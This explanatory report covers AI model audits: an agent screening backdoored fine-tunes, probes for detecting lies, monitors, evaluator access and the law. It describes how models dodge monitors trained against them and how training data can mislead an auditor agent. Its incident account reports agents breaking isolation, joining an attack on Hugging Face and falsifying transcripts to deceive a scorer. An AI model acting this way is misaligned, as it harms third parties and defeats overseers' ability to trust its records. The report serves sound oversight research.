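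The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, given instructions but no further training. It can read the customer's training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. Egler and colleagues tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, and it audited each one 20 times. In the attacks they chose, no single training example looks harmful, so content filters miss them.

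| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark it can adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and queries, ten audits combined | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The agent found almost nothing with queries alone. In many of these attacks, the model behaves well until a prompt contains a particular trigger or code, as with a trojan in an image classifier. The agent usually learned what to try by reading the training data, then used queries to confirm what it had found. An outside auditor has neither the training data nor the original model. The first row is closest to this position, but even there the agent could query the original model for comparison.

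The false-positive rates come from 100 audits of benign models, so a rate of 1% is a single false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, the detection rate for the agent with all tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%, a difference that depends entirely on that one audit. Even if the 100 audits were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. They aren't independent, because they cover only five models. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits they report.

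The choice of auditor shifts the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Egler and colleagues compared three models, giving each the training data and queries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the harmful fine-tunes the highest scores, but it also scored some benign ones highly. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the benign models low scores, but it couldn't bring out the harmful behaviour and so missed the attacks. OpenAI's o3 fell between the two. At any fixed score threshold, Claude would therefore catch more attacks but also block more honest customers. When Egler and colleagues set a separate threshold for each auditor to give 1% false positives, much of Claude's advantage over o3 disappeared, with Claude detecting 20.3% of the attacks and o3 16.6%.

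Which error matters more depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, and a company uses the best version of the agent on 10,000 jobs. The agent would catch five or six of the ten attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 20 would be correct. The company could reasonably use such an alarm to start a human review, but not to ban a customer. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because a simple audit cost about $1, compared with $120 for an average fine-tuning job.

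Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One benign model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer intends no harm, and a skilled enough agent can get almost any model to misbehave. A better auditor may therefore raise more alarms about benign models. The company has to decide whether it is looking for customers with bad intentions or for unsafe models before it can tell whether these alarms are errors.

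An attacker who knows about the agent can also write training data to mislead it, for example by including statements that the data set is harmless and that any warning signs don't count. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

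## What an outside auditor can establish

The agent that screened fine-tuned models caught almost none of the attacks with queries alone, but more than half when it could also read the training data and run other tests. Auditors ask for deeper access because of results like this, while companies resist because internal details can expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Others argue that more queries or computing power can make up for some of the missing access. Goyal and colleagues tested both views in November 2026, using trained detectors rather than GANs as auditors.

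### Why queries may not be enough

According to Casper and colleagues, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model behaves unless the auditor adds assumptions. Even the rule of three depends on how the auditor chose the inputs.

An auditor with only query access also can't tell which part of a product is responsible for a refusal. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because its model was trained to or because a separate filter blocked it. Suppose one company's filter stops 99% of such requests, but its model would answer all of them. Another company has no filter, and its model refuses 99% of the time. The auditor would measure a 1% failure rate for both. But if someone steals the weights or finds a wording that the filter misses, the first product is far more dangerous.

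Casper and colleagues regard many query-based attacks, including those that are developed on a similar model or estimate gradients, as inefficient versions of attacks that use the real gradients. With full access, an auditor can also alter a model's hidden-layer activations directly, without searching for an input that produces them. This is especially useful for language models, because activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts. However, there may be no real prompt that produces the altered activations, so the auditor still needs to confirm any failure found this way.

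An auditor who can fine-tune the target can check for dormant capabilities that queries to the finished model may not reveal. Developers train models to withhold harmful knowledge, but a small number of new training examples can undo that training.

Another of their examples is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with whoever is using it. An auditor with query access can compare the answers given to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but only on the questions the auditor thinks to ask. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do so, the model probably doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics, though the classifiers may simply be too weak. If a classifier succeeds, the model holds the information but doesn't necessarily use it.

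Casper and colleagues concede that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones, including evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and handwritten prompts. The tests on models with planted behaviours support this, since the best tools only sent text. The two kinds of attack can still find different failures. Query-based attacks often produce readable sentences, while gradient-based attacks can produce gibberish that nobody would think of trying.

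### The case for query access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum an auditor needs, and points out that the same test keeps working after the developer changes the architecture. It accepts that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice.

The paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access the audit needs. The starting hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption. Suppose a law permits a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups, and an auditor estimates the gap at 4 points, give or take 3. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor must show that the gap is larger than 5 points. The range of 1 to 7 doesn't show this, so the model passes. If the law presumes that the model does not comply, the company must show that the gap is smaller than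 5 points, and the model fails on the same data. More queries would narrow the range and usually be enough to decide whether the model complies, whichever presumption applies, without access to the model's internals.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit, and measured how well it did on examples it had not seen. Access increased in steps, from the target model's answer alone, to its scores, and then back to its first hidden layer. At each new level, they froze what the probe had already learned and added a block for the new information.

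| Task | Targets | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 weights |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 500 to 100,000 weights |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |

The results show whether one resource can replace another. In a hypothetical example, if an auditor with 100 queries and no access to internals makes the same average error as one with 50 queries and access to a hidden layer, then that access can replace 50 queries in that task. Goyal and colleagues drew curves through the combinations that did equally well, and an auditor could use such curves to bargain with a company that refuses access.

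Computing power here means the number of weights in the probe, so the study doesn't test whether a long search, or a copy of the target trained on millions of queries, can replace access. A better probe might do more with the same resources, so the results are a minimum for what each combination allows. But the curves use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

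### Fairness gaps

Queries and computing power mattered more than depth of access for estimating fairness gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 weights. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. Access helped most when the auditor had many queries but a small probe.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the target's outputs, so the precision of its estimate depends on how many people are sampled. When two groups each get a yes about half the time, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points with two people per group and 10 points with 50 per group. Access to the hidden layers gives more detail about the people in the sample but doesn't make the sample larger. For this kind of audit, an auditor would do better to bargain for records and queries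 than for activations. The task did not include the harder problem of finding the worst-treated subgroup.

### Swapped answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the target's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to notice, Goyal and colleagues chose the most similar input that had the opposite answer and about the same confidence. They then used the probe to classify each response as honest or dishonest.

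They scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the medical audits. It is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

When the probe had only the target's predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had, because a "yes" could be either the true answer or the swapped one and the prediction alone doesn't show which. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard. If an applicant has an income of £30,000 but the activations come from someone with £50,000, the first layer is the best place to find the mismatch.

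Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, so access made detection possible but far from reliable. However, that average includes the probes with very little data.

The 0.50 result also covers only a narrow case, in which the probe judged one response at a time from a classifier it had never seen. A real auditor could query the same target many times, look for contradictions, or compare its answers with decisions that customers have received. Even access to the hidden layers would not expose every kind of cheating. A company could run a separate, fairer model for audits, and that model's activations would match the auditor's queries. The auditor would then also need evidence that customers get the same model.

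### Lies of familiar and unfamiliar kinds

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

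| What the probe could see | AUROC, 100 transcripts | AUROC, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 without it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access varied between models. With only the reply text, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing layers.

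The comparison puts query access at a disadvantage, because the probe received the text as compressed word counts, which ignore word order. An auditor with a reference book could probably detect most of these lies from the replies alone, since the lies were wrong answers about factual statements. This would not work for lies about the model's own aims, because the auditor would have nothing to look up.

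The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, when the target was under pressure from a harmful request and chose a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. Access to the hidden layers made the results slightly worse in this setting, and more training data usually did the same across the new kinds of lie.

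One explanation, which Goyal and colleagues also suggest, is that the probes learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. The instruction was in the target's context, so it could leave traces in the hidden layers even though the probe never saw the prompt. Consistent with this, the Llama probe's score fell least, by 0.18, on a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. A high score on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect lies the model was not told to tell.

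Other evaluations have the same weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings.

### A hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues also cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper in which teams investigated a language model with a planted aim. A team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the aim, but the team that could only query the model did not.

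This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, and the weights may have mattered less. In the screening of fine-tuned models, for example, training data helped a great deal without any access to activations. One team's failure also doesn't show that the task is impossible with queries, since a more skilled team might have asked the right question. Goyal and colleagues mention another comparison in which probes that read a model's internals detected deception only slightly better than probes that did not.

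### When the target or its provider adapts

An audit result is useful only if the model behaves the same way for other users and continues to do so after the audit. A provider can doctor the answers it gives an auditor, so that the audit passes a model that customers never receive. A model that detects a test can behave well only during the test. A model trained against its own monitor can learn to avoid setting off alarms while keeping the behaviour that used to trigger them.

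A monitor is a program that watches a target for signs of misbehaviour, for instance by reading its answers or activations. Suppose half of all models of some kind misbehave, and a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of those and for none of the others. If it raises no alarm for a model, the chance that the model misbehaves falls from 50% to about 9%, by the same calculation as for a search that finds no trojans.

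Suppose the developer penalises the target for every alarm and continues training until the alarms stop. The target may have stopped misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways that the monitor misses. The training may well have improved the target, but the auditor needs other evidence to know, because the monitor raises no alarms in either case. Similarly, when a GAN discriminator's output settles at ½, the generator may have learned to match the real data, or the discriminator may be missing the differences.

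A developer can cause a milder form of this problem even without using a penalty in training. Suppose they make 20 versions of a model, all of which misbehave, and release one that passes the monitor. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The auditor should therefore ask whether the developer used the monitor to train the model or to choose between versions, and should keep at least one other monitor, trained on different labels, that is used for neither purpose.

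### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a shared store of software packages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is the outside account of what happened.

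The incident shows why an auditor can't assume that even a target's records are accurate. In their written reasoning, many agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI had built no such check, but the agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better forgeries.

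Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, although OpenAI had planned for two. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have rested on a much smaller and more selective sample.

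The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The investigation's scope excluded the causes in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing a repeat. The Decoder reports that METR would include the causes and countermeasures in a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

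The investigators also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but could not rerun the situation with one detail changed. A single scale from black-box to white-box access doesn't describe this well, because METR saw the agents' raw reasoning, which query access alone would not have provided, yet could not query the model.

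METR had six days to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read, so it gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' errors included leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and failing to make clear that an attempted change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to judge its own conduct. They found no specific case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

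OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation, and it allowed the report to quote at most 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right to enter would not have had to weigh that concern.

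### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports.

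Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that the team has six members and can see almost everything except user data, legal information and the models' architecture details. Anthropic can request redactions only in categories fixed in advance. These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, although withholding architectural details could hinder some work on the models' internals. Newer evaluators have less freedom, since Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve their reports.

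OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the firms can, depending on their task, see model versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, and talk with staff. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

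This covers much of what Casper and colleagues asked for, but the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because each evaluator gets only selected material. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

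Redaction leaves readers without some of the evidence behind an audit. In early November, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that the company had redacted a lot and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Even if he is right, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, much as METR had to trust some of what OpenAI told it in the summer.

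Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. They suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, like those inspectors use in other industries, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the developer could then run the tests on the real ones. This protects the weights but depends on the developer to run the tests honestly.

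### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary. So is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators are in a weak position with the companies they assess.

Some laws already require audits of narrower systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an independent auditor check an automated hiring tool for bias before its first use and every year afterwards, and to publish a summary. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for noncompliance.

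California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not count. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 and two other transparency bills, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but that Amodei no longer considers such measures sufficient. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that can block a model.

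Requiring an audit does not determine what the auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. On their evidence, a bias audit of a hiring tool needs many records but little access to the model's internals. An audit for hidden aims is likely to need the training data and the weights, and the summer's investigation suggests it would take more than six days.
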